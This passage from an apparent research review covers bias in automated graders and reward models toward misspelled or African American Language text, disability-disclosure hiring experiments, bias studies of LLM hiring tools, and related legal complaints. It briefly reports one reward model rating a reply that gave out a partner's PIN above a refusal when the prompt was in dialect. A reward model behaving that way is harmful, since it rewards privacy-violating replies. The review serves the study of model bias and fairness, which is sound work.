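The design of the grader may explain part of the remaining difference. Llama and Qwen had to give an overall score, which a general impression of quality could affect. In Walsh and Ivan's system, the language model answers questions about specific features, and the regression uses only those answers. Informal wording could still lower the score if the model failed to recognise a feature expressed in slang.

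GPT-5 is also a newer generation of model than Llama 3.3 or Qwen 2.5. Walsh and Ivan cite earlier work in which more capable models coped better with typing errors, and they warn that their result may not hold for weaker models. Both work for Acuity Insights, which runs the test. Giving the same informal answers to both kinds of grader, each built on the same language model, would show how much the grader's design matters.

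Human graders are not necessarily fairer. Walsh and Ivan note that earlier studies found human raters scored texts with spelling errors very differently from texts without them. A well-designed automated grader could therefore treat poor spellers better than a person would.

### Dialect and reward models

Dialects have their own grammar, so a grader is wrong to treat a dialect as a set of errors. Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025), in *Rejected Dialects*, examined this in 17 reward models rather than in graders of students' work. They took 1,843 prompts from a standard benchmark, each with a better and a worse reply, and used translation rules to convert them from White Mainstream English to African American Language.

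All 17 models became less accurate at picking the better reply, by 4 percentage points on average and 7 at most. The drop was significant for 12 of them. One reward model scored a refusal higher than a reply that gave out a PIN when the prompt was "What is my partner's iPhone PIN?", but scored the reply with the PIN higher when the prompt was changed to "What my partner iPhone PIN?"

All the models also scored the mainstream version of a reply higher than its translation. But the gap may partly reflect unnatural text in the translations. Speakers of African American Language rated one set of translation rules only 3.01 out of 5 for naturalness, and some of the altered spellings, such as "uploat" for "upload", look like typos.

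The results for human-written text were mixed. On 2,365 pairs, mostly Twitter posts with mainstream versions written by people, six models significantly favoured the mainstream version, nine favoured African American Language and two showed no clear preference. This test is imperfect too, because the texts had no prompts and differed from the replies that reward models usually score. There is fairly strong evidence that reward models are less accurate on translated text, but only weak evidence that they score the dialect lower as people write it.

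When the prompt was in African American Language, every model preferred a reply in mainstream English. This preference does not always disadvantage the user. Mire and colleagues cite a study in which speakers of African American Language found a chatbot that used the dialect less trustworthy than one that used standard English. A fair evaluator would have to know which dialect the user wanted in the reply, rather than reward replies that match the prompt.

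### When style is part of the skill

Walsh and Ivan point out that spelling, vocabulary and sentence structure are relevant to a test of language proficiency but not to their test of professional skills. Similarly, the deduction for informal language in Jadhav and colleagues' experiment was unjustified because the instructions excluded style, but it would be justified in an exam on formal academic writing. A good grader should therefore change its scores when the instructions change. An examiner can check this by having the grader score the same essays twice, once with instructions to include style and once with instructions to exclude it.

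Whether a solution that needed a hint should get less credit also depends on what the test is for. Giving less credit is fair if the test certifies that someone can solve equations alone. But if the test measures whether someone can learn to solve them, a student who asks for a hint and then solves the next problem has shown that ability.

None of the three studies of writing and dialect tested how evaluators treat disabled people. Jadhav and colleagues say a penalty for informal language might harm neurodivergent students, among others, but they wrote all the answers themselves. They also cite an earlier study of nine language models that included disability, but it measured how the models adapted explanations to different students, not how they graded their work. Walsh and Ivan's random errors are a poor substitute for dyslexic spelling, which often follows the sound of a word and can produce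 a different real word. A grader might handle such errors better or worse than random ones.

Spoken tests make it harder to separate form from skill. A grader that counts pauses and repetitions as a lack of fluency would mark down a person who stutters, however well that person knew the language. This might be defensible in a test of vocal delivery but not in a history exam taken orally. A grader that works from an automatic transcript could count transcription errors as mistakes in the answer if the software mistranscribed a deaf speaker or someone with dysarthria (a condition that affects the muscles used in speech). Artificially altered text cannot reveal either problem, so developers need to test these graders on recordings of people who speak in these ways.

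## What happens to job applicants who tell employers about a disability?

In most field experiments, employers reply less often to applicants who mention a disability. Disclosure cut replies by about a quarter in an American experiment and a Swedish one, and by half or more in two Canadian ones. But a large experiment with software and data-entry jobs found no gap. There is far less research on applicants who also ask for an accommodation.

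### How a correspondence experiment works

A correspondence experiment applies the matched-pair test to employers. Researchers invent applicants with equally good records, answer real job advertisements, and count the positive replies, or callbacks. Because a random draw decides which applications mention a disability, the employers who receive a disclosure should resemble the others on average, and any difference in callbacks too large to be chance comes from the disclosure. Employment statistics cannot isolate this effect, because disabled people also differ from others in average education and in the costs of working, such as adapted transport.

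Some researchers send each employer two applications, only one of which mentions a disability. This keeps differences between employers from affecting the comparison, but two similar applications may make the employer suspicious, and one candidate may change how the employer sees the other. Sending each employer only one application avoids both problems but requires more vacancies.

### Accounting jobs in the United States

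*The Disability Employment Puzzle* (Ameri, Schur and colleagues, 2015) describes the first such experiment on disability in the US. The researchers answered 6,016 advertisements for accountants in the summer of 2013, sending one application to each employer. A third of the cover letters disclosed a spinal cord injury, a third disclosed Asperger's syndrome (a form of autism), and a third mentioned no disability.

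The researchers chose accounting because neither condition should limit performance in a job whose core tasks are mostly technical work with records. Earlier research had also found that computer users with spinal cord injuries earned about as much as other computer users. A gap in this occupation is therefore harder to attribute to real differences in productivity.

In every letter, the applicant described voluntary work for a disability organisation, so the volunteering cannot explain a difference in replies. In the disclosing letters, he also said that he had the condition himself, that it did not interfere with the skills the job needed, and that he would be happy to answer questions about it.

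Employers expressed interest in 6.58% of the applicants who mentioned no disability and 4.87% of those who did, a reduction of 26%. The gap was almost the same for the two disabilities. Because employers so rarely expressed interest, the estimate is imprecise. The gap was 1.71 percentage points, with a rough 95% confidence interval of 0.4 to 3.0 points. Expressions of interest included requests for more documents and suggestions to apply for another post. Interview requests alone were only 11% lower for applicants who mentioned a disability, a difference that could be due to chance.

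On the other hand, the effect on employers who knew about the disability may be larger than 26%, because some employers probably never read the cover letter that disclosed it, and software may have rejected some applications before anyone saw them.

Half of the CVs were for recent graduates and half for certified accountants with six years' experience. Disclosing a disability reduced employers' interest more for the experienced applicants, by 34% or 2.57 percentage points, compared with 0.86 points for the graduates. Ameri and colleagues suggest that employers may read an experienced candidate's letter more carefully, so the gap for graduates may be small partly because some employers missed the disclosure. Employers may also see more risk in filling a better-paid post. An older French experiment that Ameri and colleagues cite found the opposite pattern. Among highly qualified applicants,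 non-disabled people were 1.78 times as likely as wheelchair users to get a positive reply, compared with 3.2 times as likely among moderately qualified applicants.

### Does disability law reduce the gap?

The Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA) bans discrimination and requires reasonable accommodations, but it exempts private employers with fewer than 15 employees. Ameri and colleagues found the largest gap among these firms. In one analysis, disclosing a disability lowered the chance of an interview request by 3.6 percentage points at firms covered by neither the ADA nor state law, and ADA coverage offset 2.6 of those points.

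The law might explain this difference, but so might other features of large firms, which are more likely to have a personnel department and experience of employing disabled people. A stricter test compares firms just below and just above 15 employees, which should be similar except for their legal duties. If the law caused the difference, employers' treatment of disabled applicants should improve abruptly at 15 employees, but the researchers found no clear sign of this.

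The gap narrowed instead because replies to applicants without a disability, which were unusually common at very small firms, became less frequent as firms approached 15 employees. Replies to disabled applicants stayed fairly level. Firms just under that size may follow the law early because they expect to grow, which would hide its effect. But state laws, which cover about half of the exempt firms, made no clear difference either.

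The results count against a common criticism of the ADA, that the duty to pay for accommodations makes employers avoid disabled applicants. If that were the main effect, the gap should have been larger at firms that had this duty.

### Two experiments in Quebec

For *Physical Disability and Labor Market Discrimination* (2018), Bellemare, Goussé and colleagues sent applications to 1,477 private firms in and around Montréal and Québec City in 2016 and 2017. The jobs were secretary, receptionist, accounting clerk and computer programmer. About 62% of the letters said that the applicant had used a wheelchair since an accident and that this did not affect the quality of their work.

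The paper's main text and results table give callback rates of 7.2% for applicants with a disability and 14.4% for those without. The abstract mistakenly reverses these figures, which would mean that disclosure doubled an applicant's chances. Both rates count only requests for an interview.

The journal article that followed, *Physical Disability and Labor Market Discrimination* (Bellemare, Goussé and colleagues, 2023), reports a much larger fall of 25 percentage points. That figure comes from a second experiment, which the researchers first described in *Video Resumes and Job Search Outcomes* (2020). It covered 2,021 firms and only secretarial and reception jobs, and some applicants included a link to a video of themselves. The researchers also counted requests for more information as callbacks. The online appendix gives the results for interview requests alone, which makes the two experiments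 comparable.

| Experiment and applications | What counted as a callback | No disability | Wheelchair user | Gap in points | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First, all four jobs | Interview request | 14.4% | 7.2% | 7.2 | 50% |
| First, secretaries and receptionists | Interview request | 16.2% | 6.4% | 9.8 | 61% |
| Second, with and without video | Interview request | 28.4% | 10.8% | 17.6 | 62% |
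| Second, with and without video | Interview or information request | 52.7% | 25.2% | 27.5 | 52% |
| Second, without video | Interview or information request | 45.0% | 19.9% | 25.1 | 56% |

The gaps range from 7 to 28 percentage points, but the relative fall is between 50% and 62% in every row. Much of the apparent difference between the experiments arises because employers in the second replied more often to everyone. Unemployment in Quebec had fallen from 7.1% in 2016 to 5.1% in 2019, and the broader definition of a callback raised reply rates further. *A Comment on "Physical Disability and Labor Market Discrimination"* (Notte, De Bundel and de Pierpont de Burnot, 2025) reproduced the journal article's results and found no errors, although the public data contained too few variables for extensive checks.

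The penalty varied widely between jobs in the first experiment. Disclosure cut the interview rate from about 15% to 4% for secretaries, from 17% to 8% for receptionists and from 12% to 3% for accounting clerks. For programmers, the rate fell only from 12.7% to 11.9%, but with 370 applications the margin of error is about 7 points either way, so there could still be a substantial penalty.

### Access and cost as explanations

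An employer might turn down a wheelchair user because the office has steps, so Bellemare and colleagues visited 611 of the firms in the first experiment to check their accessibility. At accessible firms, 10.8% of applicants who disclosed a disability got an interview request, compared with 18.8% of applicants without a disability, a gap of about 8 points. At inaccessible firms, the rates were 5.1% and 17.7%, a gap of about 13 points. Bellemare and colleagues conclude that access does not explain the gap. It may play a modest role, but most of the gap remains at accessible firms.

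The cost of adapting the workplace explains even less. About half of the disclosing letters told the employer that it was entitled to financial support covering this cost in full. The interview rate was 7.5% for these letters and 7.1% for the other disclosing letters. Employers may have doubted the offer, or expected burdens that it did not cover, such as paperwork.

The researchers also calculated how many firms must be discriminating to produce the fall in callbacks. Suppose that discriminating firms never interview a wheelchair user, while the others treat everyone alike. The share of discriminating firms is then

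(callback rate without a disability − callback rate with one) / (callback rate without a disability)

In the first experiment, the estimated share of firms that discriminate against wheelchair users is 49.7%. This is a minimum, because the share must be higher if discriminating firms sometimes interview wheelchair users. The calculation assumes that discriminating and non-discriminating firms respond equally often to applicants who mention no disability.

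### Sweden, and the jobs with no gap

Bjørnshagen, Rooth and Ugreninov (2023), in *Disability, Gender and Hiring Discrimination*, sent two applications to each of 1,024 vacancies in Stockholm, Gothenburg and Malmö. One applicant in each pair disclosed using a wheelchair in both the cover letter and the CV, which made the disclosure harder to miss than in the American experiment. The non-disabled applicants received 33% more interview invitations. This means wheelchair users received 25% fewer, close to the American figure for general interest.

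Disabled men and women fared equally badly on average. The researchers found no evidence of discrimination in some of the seven occupations, and discrimination against only men or only women in others. Some of this variation may be chance, since they had about 146 vacancies per occupation on average and divided these between men and women.

The strongest contrary evidence comes from a Rutgers University experiment that covered 12,032 vacancies for software developers and data-entry clerks, twice as many vacancies as the accounting experiment. Equal shares of the letters disclosed a spinal cord injury, post-traumatic stress disorder, a hearing impairment, or no disability. In both occupations, employers showed as much interest in applicants who disclosed a disability as in those who did not.

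The software result agrees with the small difference for programmers in Quebec. Bellemare and colleagues suspected that high skill protects applicants, but data entry is low-skilled work. Technology may also equalise opportunities in some occupations, but working at a computer cannot be enough, because accountants and secretaries also do most of their work on one, and disabled applicants for those jobs did face a penalty.

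Reviews of the wider literature find that applicants who disclose a disability are penalised, but they don't support a single figure for the penalty. Lippens, Vermeiren and Baert (2021), in *The state of hiring discrimination*, pooled the results of nearly all recent correspondence experiments and found that disabled candidates faced discrimination at least as severe as that faced by visible racial or ethnic groups. IZA World of Labor's *Hiring discrimination across vulnerable groups* cautions that relatively few field experiments have examined disability. In *Disability discrimination in hiring* (2025), Schwitter, Chatzitheochari and Liebe reviewed 69 experiments of various kinds published since 1972. They found significant differences in callbacks, but the size of the difference varied between studies, so a penalty measured for one job is a poor guide to the penalty for another.

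### Asking for an accommodation

Asking for help reveals more than disclosing a disability does, because the employer also learns of a need that may take money or time to meet. The letters in the American and Swedish experiments requested nothing and stated that the disability would not affect the applicant's work.

The Quebec letters about financial support come closest to separating the two. Unlike the other letters that disclosed a disability, they implied that the workplace would need adapting, and callbacks barely changed. But they also promised to cover the expense, so the offer of money may have offset any reluctance the need for adaptation caused.

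Ameri and Kurtzberg (2022), in *The disclosure dilemma*, studied how 1,917 people responded to a job applicant's request for an accommodation. According to Public Health Post's *Disability Disclosure*, the participants had management experience and watched or heard short clips of a simulated interview with a young woman. She mentioned needing an accommodation for chronic pain early in the interview, late or not at all, and asked for either a small or a large increase on the proposed salary. Participants then rated how employable she was.

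Asking for an accommodation lowered the applicant's ratings, whether she asked early or late. Her ratings fell further when participants only heard her than when they could also see her. Asking for a large salary increase also lowered her ratings, especially when she had mentioned the accommodation late, just before the salary. An applicant who makes two requests close together may therefore seem more demanding than one who spreads them out.

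Ameri and Kurtzberg suggest that applicants wait until they have an offer before making a request. That may be sensible, but the experiment compared requests made during an interview with no request, so it didn't test requests made after an offer. It also didn't include an applicant who mentioned chronic pain without making a request. The lower ratings could therefore come from the condition, the request or both. Adding that applicant, and a non-disabled one who asked for a similar change for another reason, would help to separate these effects.

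### Timing and wording

The timing of disclosure made no difference to callbacks in the second Quebec experiment. An actress recorded the same script in an office chair and in a wheelchair, and the camera showed the chair after either 13 or 51 seconds of an 84-second video. The researchers expected employers to be less likely to reject her if they heard about her skills first. Employers did watch for longer when the disclosure came later.

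Including a video raised the callback rate from 45% to 55% for applicants without a disability and from 20% to 27% for wheelchair users. Bellemare and colleagues take this to mean that both groups benefit equally from making a good impression. But applications with a video did not mention the wheelchair in the cover letter, and about a third of employers never opened the link, so those employers never learned of the disability. This may account for part of the improvement among wheelchair users. It also means that the timing of the disclosure could have affected fewer employers.

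Advisers sometimes recommend careful wording instead. *To Say or Not to Say* (Lyons, Martinez and colleagues, 2016) distinguishes "claiming" a disability from "downplaying" it. In a CV, claiming emphasises positive qualities associated with the disability, such as persistence, while downplaying draws attention to the applicant's other characteristics.

*Discrimination Against People With Disabilities in Hiring and Strategies to Reduce It* tested both strategies in two survey experiments, with 445 and 1,999 participants, and a field experiment with 1,509 applications. When asked directly which candidate they would advance, employers gave socially acceptable answers. The researchers then used the Bayesian Truth Serum, a scoring method that rewards answers that turn out to be more common than respondents predicted. This gives people less reason to choose the respectable answer. With this method,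 employers discriminated against candidates who disclosed a disability. Neither strategy reduced the discrimination, and some wordings made it worse. In the field experiment, employers again discriminated against applicants who disclosed, and claiming had a negative effect.

This makes it less puzzling that most applicants in the American, Swedish and first Quebec experiments faced a penalty even though they all told employers that their disability would not affect their work. None of the letters disclosed the disability without this reassurance, so the reassurance could have helped a little, done nothing or drawn attention to a problem the employer had not considered. The survey results also suggest that simulated interviews may understate the penalty, because participants know that researchers are studying their answers.

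### After the callback

A correspondence experiment ends when the employer replies. The applicants are fictitious, so they cannot attend an interview, receive an offer or show how well they do the job. The effect of disclosure on callbacks may differ from its effect on getting hired.

At the interview rates in Quebec's first experiment, a wheelchair user who sends 100 applications gets about 14 interviews without disclosing the disability and 7 after disclosing it. If the seven additional employers would reject the applicant on seeing the wheelchair, staying silent leads to seven wasted journeys and no more offers. If some of those employers would change their minds at the interview, staying silent leads to more offers. La Croisé, a Quebec organisation that helps disabled people find work, told Bellemare and colleagues that many of its clients mention a wheelchair in the cover letter to avoid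 visiting firms that are inaccessible or unwilling to adapt.

Someone with chronic pain or dyslexia faces a different choice, because an interviewer may never notice the condition. Not disclosing it could protect them for longer, but it could also mean going without an accommodation during the interview and performing worse. None of these experiments measured that disadvantage.

The experiments measure what happens to applicants who disclose a disability, not the disadvantage of disabled applicants as a group. Ameri and colleagues expect that most disabled applicants would not disclose in an application. The evidence also covers some disabilities better than others. Much of it concerns wheelchair users in office jobs, while disabled workers are overrepresented in manual and service occupations.

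Even the measured size of the discrimination can be misleading if employers are less certain about one group. Suppose employers think disabled and non-disabled applicants are equally able on average, but feel less sure about any particular disabled person. When the invented CVs are strong, most candidates meet the employer's standard, and the greater uncertainty puts more disabled candidates at risk of falling below it. With weak CVs, the same uncertainty would help them. Bellemare and colleagues found no significant difference in uncertainty between the groups, but their estimate was too imprecise to rule one out.

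Evidence about disclosure at work comes mainly from hypothetical cases. For *The Disability-Authenticity Dilemma*, Foster-Gimbel, Ameri and Kurtzberg asked 2,636 employed people to read introductions from three imaginary teammates, one of whom mentioned a prosthetic arm, dyslexia or depression. On a seven-point scale, participants were about 0.6 points less comfortable working with the teammate who had depression than with either of the others. Ratings did not improve in versions that added that this person had the skills for the job and was committed to it. Participants who had a disability or long-term health condition reacted the same way.

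## Do AI hiring tools penalise disclosure, silence and requests for accommodation?

Language models that choose between job applicants tend to prefer those who say they have no disability. One model was even less likely to choose applicants who declined to answer than those who disclosed a disability. But these results come from older models and artificial tasks. There is much less evidence about the products employers use, and most of it is allegations in legal complaints.

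### Yes, no or no answer

Many employers ask applicants whether they have a disability, often as part of a diversity programme, and let them decline to answer. Kamruzzaman and Kim (2025), in *The Impact of Disability Disclosure on Fairness and Bias*, tested how each answer affects a language model's choice of candidate. They gave the model three candidates with the same name, gender and race. One reported a present or past disability, one reported none, and one replied "I do not want to answer". The prompt described the candidates as similar in qualifications, education and experience, and told the model to select one.

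The jobs covered 16 occupations, from cashier to data scientist, in fields where the employment rates of disabled and non-disabled people differ by less than 2%. The five models (GPT-4o-mini, Gemma 2 9B, Mistral 7B, Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.2 3B) each made about 102,000 choices, with the candidates in random order.

Every model chose the candidate without a disability most often in every occupation. Llama 3.2 and Mistral preferred the silent candidate to the one who disclosed. GPT-4o-mini chose the silent candidate least often, so declining to answer is not reliably neutral.

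Rough estimates from the study's chi-squared statistics, which measure how far the choices depart from an even split, suggest that Qwen chose the candidate who reported no disability about 86% of the time and GPT-4o-mini about 79%, when chance would give 33%. Gemma showed the weakest preference, choosing that candidate somewhere between 49% and 65% of the time.

Kamruzzaman and Kim also asked the models to explain their choices. For a design job, Mistral wrote that the candidate it chose had apparently built a career "without needing accommodations" and might be more confident. The researchers often found similar assumptions in the responses they inspected, such as that a disabled employee would need accommodations or adapt less well to the workplace. However, an explanation written after a choice doesn't prove what caused the choice.

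### What a forced choice exaggerates

A forced choice between equal candidates can turn a tiny preference into a large difference in outcomes. Suppose a model would score the three candidates 8.5, 8.4 and 8.4 out of ten. The first candidate always wins if the model has to pick one, but all three get an interview if the employer sees everyone who scores above 7. The experiment is therefore more relevant to tools that rank many similar applicants for a few places than to tools that check each applicant against a minimum standard.

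The profiles also contained only a name, a gender, a race and the disability answer, so the models had no work history to compare. The prompt included a long definition of disability, with examples from diabetes to cerebral palsy, which may have drawn more attention to the answer. The same answer might matter less if the models were given full CVs and a job description.

Employers are also supposed to keep these answers away from whoever selects the candidates, so the experiment shows only what could happen if the answers reached a model anyway. All five models were small or low-cost, dated from 2024 or earlier, and were much less capable than those available in 2026.

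### Awards that mention a disability

A CV can reveal a disability even if the applicant never answers a question about it. In *Identifying and Improving Disability Bias in GPT-Based Resume Screening*, Glazko, Mohammed and colleagues (2024) started with the CV of one of the researchers, a disabled graduate student in computer science. They made a second version that added a leadership award, a scholarship, a panel appearance and membership of a student organisation. Each addition named a disability (for example, "National Association of Deaf Students").

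GPT-4 then ranked the two versions for a research job at a large software company. The CV with the extra items contained everything in the other, so it should have come first every time, but it did so in only 15 of 60 trials. The researchers tried to correct this with a customised GPT-4 instructed to avoid bias against disabled people and to apply principles of inclusion and disability justice. The table shows how often the longer CV came first in ten trials.

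| Disability named in the CV | Standard GPT-4 | Customised GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| "Disability", unspecified | 5 | 10 |
| Blindness | 5 | 8 |
| Deafness | 1 | 9 |
| Cerebral palsy | 2 | 5 |
| Autism | 0 | 3 |
| Depression | 2 | 2 |
| All (out of 60) | 15 | 37 |

The instructions helped most when the CV mentioned deafness and made no difference when it mentioned depression. Only the improvements for deafness and unspecified disability were statistically significant, which is unsurprising with only ten trials per CV.

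The standard model's explanations often described the disabled candidate's experience as narrow. One cited less emphasis on leadership in the autism version, although that CV had an additional leadership award. GPT-4 mentioned "DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion) 290 times when discussing the longer CVs and 113 times when discussing the others. The longer CV listed three items of DEI service rather than two, so the number of mentions rose by a much larger proportion than the number of items.

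Glazko and colleagues found that GPT-4 did not penalise additional awards unrelated to disability, so extra awards alone do not explain the low rankings. But the extra items suggest advocacy as well as disability, and some of GPT-4's explanations treated advocacy as a distraction from technical work. The American accounting experiment avoided this problem by including voluntary work for a disability organisation in every letter. In the GPT-4 study, a comparison with a non-disabled student who had the same record of advocacy would have helped to separate the effects of disability and advocacy.

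The experiment also could not show whether the repair leads the model to favour disabled candidates with weaker records. The custom instructions told the model to advocate inclusive hiring, which could have this effect, but the CV that mentioned a disability was always the stronger one. The study used only one person's CV and one job, so the exact proportions may not apply elsewhere.

### Accommodations nobody asked for

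Models also discuss disabled candidates differently. For *ABLEIST* (2025), Phutane, Jung and colleagues had six models write 2,820 conversations in which two hiring managers discuss an applicant for a job as a teacher or software developer. The models included GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7, Gemini 2.5 and DeepSeek-V3. Most applicants were blind, were autistic or had cerebral palsy, and many profiles also gave a gender, nationality or caste. A baseline profile had none of these details.

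The researchers used GPT-5 to check the conversations for eight kinds of harmful language, after comparing its labels with human experts'. These include doubting a disabled person's competence, valuing the person as a symbol of diversity, and offering help without evidence that the person wants it. At least one appeared in 99.7% of the conversations about disabled candidates, compared with 43.3% of the baseline conversations.

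Some of these conversations cast doubt on the candidate. In one by Llama 3.1, a speaker questioned how a blind teacher could manage a classroom. Others contained praise that was also a stereotype. In one by Gemini, a manager speculated that an autistic developer might write "bug-free code". Such praise could help someone get a job, but it also sets a standard that nobody can meet.

Phutane and colleagues measured language rather than hiring decisions, and a single instance was enough for a conversation to count, so the 99.7% figure does not show that the models would reject nearly every disabled applicant. The threshold was low enough that 43.3% of the conversations about someone with no stated disability also met it. Some of the language could be sensible planning, such as a manager's suggestion to provide assistive technology. The prompt also gave few facts besides the candidate's identity,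 age and experience, which made the disability an obvious topic.

The conversations show that models readily mention accommodations when a candidate has only disclosed a disability. Mistral's explanation for its choice of designer contained the same association. A model may therefore treat disclosure as an implied request for help and apply any penalty it attaches to such requests. None of the three experiments included a candidate who asked for an accommodation, so they cannot show whether an explicit request would lower a candidate's chances further.

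### Newer models and a product in use

Results for older models may not predict the direction of bias in newer ones. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, tested 14 models, from GPT-3.5 to the leading models of mid-2026, on pairs of applications with names associated with different races. Each model assessed 24,024 pairs. The bias reversed direction between earlier and later generations. The audit also covered gender, but not disability. *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution* (2026) describes disability bias in AI hiring as underexamined. Bias against disabled candidates could have shrunk, grown or reversed since 2024.

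Evidence from a hiring assessment in actual use is more encouraging. Glazko and colleagues describe a study by Kassier and colleagues (2023) that used data on 400,000 people to compare candidates who had used accommodations for colour blindness, dyslexia or ADHD with those who had not. The assessment's scoring models included measures to prevent unequal outcomes between groups, and the study found these measures effective.

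This study addresses accommodation more directly than any of the experiments with language models, and its sample is much larger. But it concerns one type of interactive assessment, whose developers had tried to make it fair. It also covers people who received an accommodation, so it provides little evidence about those who asked for one and did not get it.

### A request for captions at Intuit

In its *Complaint of Discrimination* (2025), the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) alleges that this happened to D.K., a Deaf Pawnee woman who had worked for the financial software company Intuit during several tax seasons. According to the complaint, she applied for promotion to seasonal manager in 2024, and Intuit required a recorded video interview on a HireVue platform. She knew that the platform did not subtitle all of its spoken instructions and questions, so she asked for captions typed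 by a person.

Intuit replied that she could turn on subtitles in the software, but when she started the interview there was no such option. She had to rely on her web browser's automatic captions, which made more mistakes, especially with complicated words. Intuit rejected her application, and she later received a feedback email with advice to give more concise answers and "practice active listening".

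The complaint concerns the interview format as well as the refused request for captions. Captions would have helped D.K. understand the questions, but would not have made automatic transcription of her answers more accurate. HireVue's platform can transcribe speech automatically and score the transcript. The ACLU cites research in which speech recognition systems got, on average, half the words wrong when the speaker was deaf or hard of hearing. It also alleges that Intuit already knew of the problem, because software that checked whether D.K. followed her scripts with customers had failed to recognise her words correctly due to her deaf accent and had given her a low score.

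The ACLU alleges that D.K. was harmed by doing the interview without captions and by the way the software handled her speech. It does not allege that asking for captions lowered her score. However, D.K. feared that asking to skip the video interview would hurt her chances, so she did not ask. Expecting a penalty can therefore stop someone from making a request, whether or not the penalty exists.

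The evidence that software caused the rejection is indirect. The complaint gives no interview score for D.K. The ACLU infers that she probably scored low, based on the known weaknesses of speech recognition and on the feedback, which D.K. believed HireVue's software had generated. Public Justice (2025), a legal organisation also representing her, announced on 19 March 2025 that the complaint had gone to Colorado's civil rights agency and the federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC). There appears to be no public ruling.

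### An emotion test that resembles an autism diagnosis

Some assessments may reveal a disability that the applicant has chosen not to mention. On 6 October 2026, the ACLU (2026) and its Northern California affiliate asked California's Civil Rights Department to investigate Criteria Corporation, which sells hiring assessments. Their main concern is Emotify, a test of "emotional intelligence" in which applicants match facial expressions to descriptions of emotions.

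The ACLU alleges that the test closely resembles tests clinicians use to diagnose autism. Autistic applicants could therefore get low scores even if they could do the job well. If the job doesn't depend on reading faces, those low scores would be a result of the test's format.

In the complaint, the ACLU also argues that a test probably counts as a disability inquiry if it gives the employer much the same information as a diagnostic test. Californian and federal law prohibit employers from asking about disabilities or requiring medical examinations before they make a conditional job offer. The ACLU can make this argument without showing that autistic applicants score lower.

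The same concern arose over ADEPT-15, a personality test challenged in an earlier ACLU complaint. Legal Dive reported that applicants had to rate their agreement with statements such as "I have difficulty determining how someone feels by looking at their face". An autistic applicant could answer honestly and reveal a trait associated with autism, or answer falsely to keep it private. The Criteria complaint is a request for an investigation, and its allegations remain unproven.

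### Workday and gaps in a work history

The disability claims in *Mobley v. Workday* also concern inference, but from an applicant's record rather than a test. Workday sells recruitment software that can compare applications with job requirements and bring past applicants to recruiters' attention. Derek Mobley sued the company in 2023. He identifies himself as having anxiety and depression, according to Fisher Phillips' *Discrimination Lawsuit Over Workday’s AI Hiring Tools Can Proceed as Class Action* (2025). He alleges that he applied for more than 100 jobs with employers that used Workday's tools, and that all of them rejected him.

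The judge dismissed the claim that Workday intended to discriminate but allowed claims of disparate impact (Columbus' BIN 1230, *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action*, 2026). Disparate impact occurs when an apparently neutral practice disproportionately harms a protected group. Another plaintiff, Jill Hughes, alleges that hiring algorithms can use signs of illness, such as medical leave or patterns that suggest treatment and recovery. HR Dive also lists interruptions in employment and reports that the plaintiffs link these signs to conditions such as cancer and asthma.

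An invented example shows how this could work without any information about health. Suppose 40% of applicants who have had a serious illness have a gap in their work history, compared with 10% of other applicants. A tool rejects half of all applicants with a gap and a tenth of those without one. It would then reject 26% of the first group and 14% of the second:

0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.26

0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.14

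An applicant who keeps silent about the illness could still be at a disadvantage. Silence might even make things worse if an explanation would have led the employer to disregard the gap.

Workday denies the allegations, saying in a statement quoted by The American Bazaar that its technology "looks only at job qualifications" and not at traits such as disability. That would not rule out the mechanism Hughes describes, because a tool can treat continuous employment as a qualification. But no one has yet shown that Workday's tools use gaps or medical leave in this way.

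The court has not decided that question. On 22 June 2026, it let Hughes's disability claim continue, but the dispute was about whether the plaintiffs had permission to add the new allegations, according to Maatman, Brown and Underwood's *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*. The EEOC had earlier filed a brief supporting Mobley, but Seyfarth Shaw's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026) reports that the agency had not brought any case of its own over an employer's use of AI.

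In September 2026, the plaintiffs asked the court to let them represent nationwide classes of applicants, including one for disability discrimination. Workday opposed the request on 10 November. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of the filings, *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), the company argues that employers make the decisions, and that each customer chooses whether to switch on the disputed features and how to configure them. If so, two Workday customers could treat the same CV differently, which would make it harder to prove a common cause.

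Workday also points out that the plaintiffs' declarations describe the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had enabled a disputed feature and nearly 500 that had not. This counts somewhat against the claim that the features caused the rejections. But most job applications fail, so a list of failures is weak evidence about whether the features made failure more likely. It would be better to compare the success rates of similar applicants with and without gaps, at employers that used the features and at employers that did not.

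In May 2025, the court allowed applicants to join the case as a group, but only for age discrimination claims. The court will hear arguments on the proposed classes, including the disability class, on 9 March 2027.

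## Why would an evaluator treat silence or a request as bad news?

Silence is bad news when people with good news usually speak. A request is bad news when the people who make it tend to do worse, or when the evaluator wrongly expects them to. Economists worked out most of this reasoning in the 1970s and 1980s to explain how employers judge workers and buyers judge goods when they can't see the quality. The theory predicts when an evaluator would penalise silence and what would shrink the penalty, but it doesn't prove that any particular employer or AI system works this way.

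### Signals that cost able people less

Spence (1973), in *Job Market Signaling*, asked when something an employer can see, such as a degree, is good evidence of how productive an applicant will be. The main condition is that getting the signal takes productive people less money, time or effort than it takes unproductive people. If it took everyone the same amount, everyone would make the same choice and employers couldn't use the signal to tell applicants apart.

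In Spence's example, half the workers produce 1 and the other half produce 2. Getting y units of education costs a less productive worker y and a more productive one y/2. Suppose employers pay 2 to anyone with at least 1.5 units of education and 1 to everyone else. After paying for 1.5 units, a less productive worker would keep 2 − 1.5 = 0.5 and a more productive one would keep 2 − 0.75 = 1.25. Either would earn 1 without the education, so it is worthwhile only for the more productive worker.

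Employers then find that educated workers really are more productive, although education adds nothing to anyone's output in this example. Both groups end up worse off than if employers had ignored education and paid everyone the average of 1.5.

The condition can fail for disabled people. Suppose a deaf student is in the more productive half, but the lectures have no captions, so education costs this student as much as it costs a less productive one. The student would have only 0.5 left after the cost of the degree, so the student doesn't get it, and employers mistake the student for a less productive worker. Captions would lower the cost and make the degree good evidence again. An accommodation can therefore make an assessment more accurate, and a penalty for requesting one works against that.

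### How silence unravels

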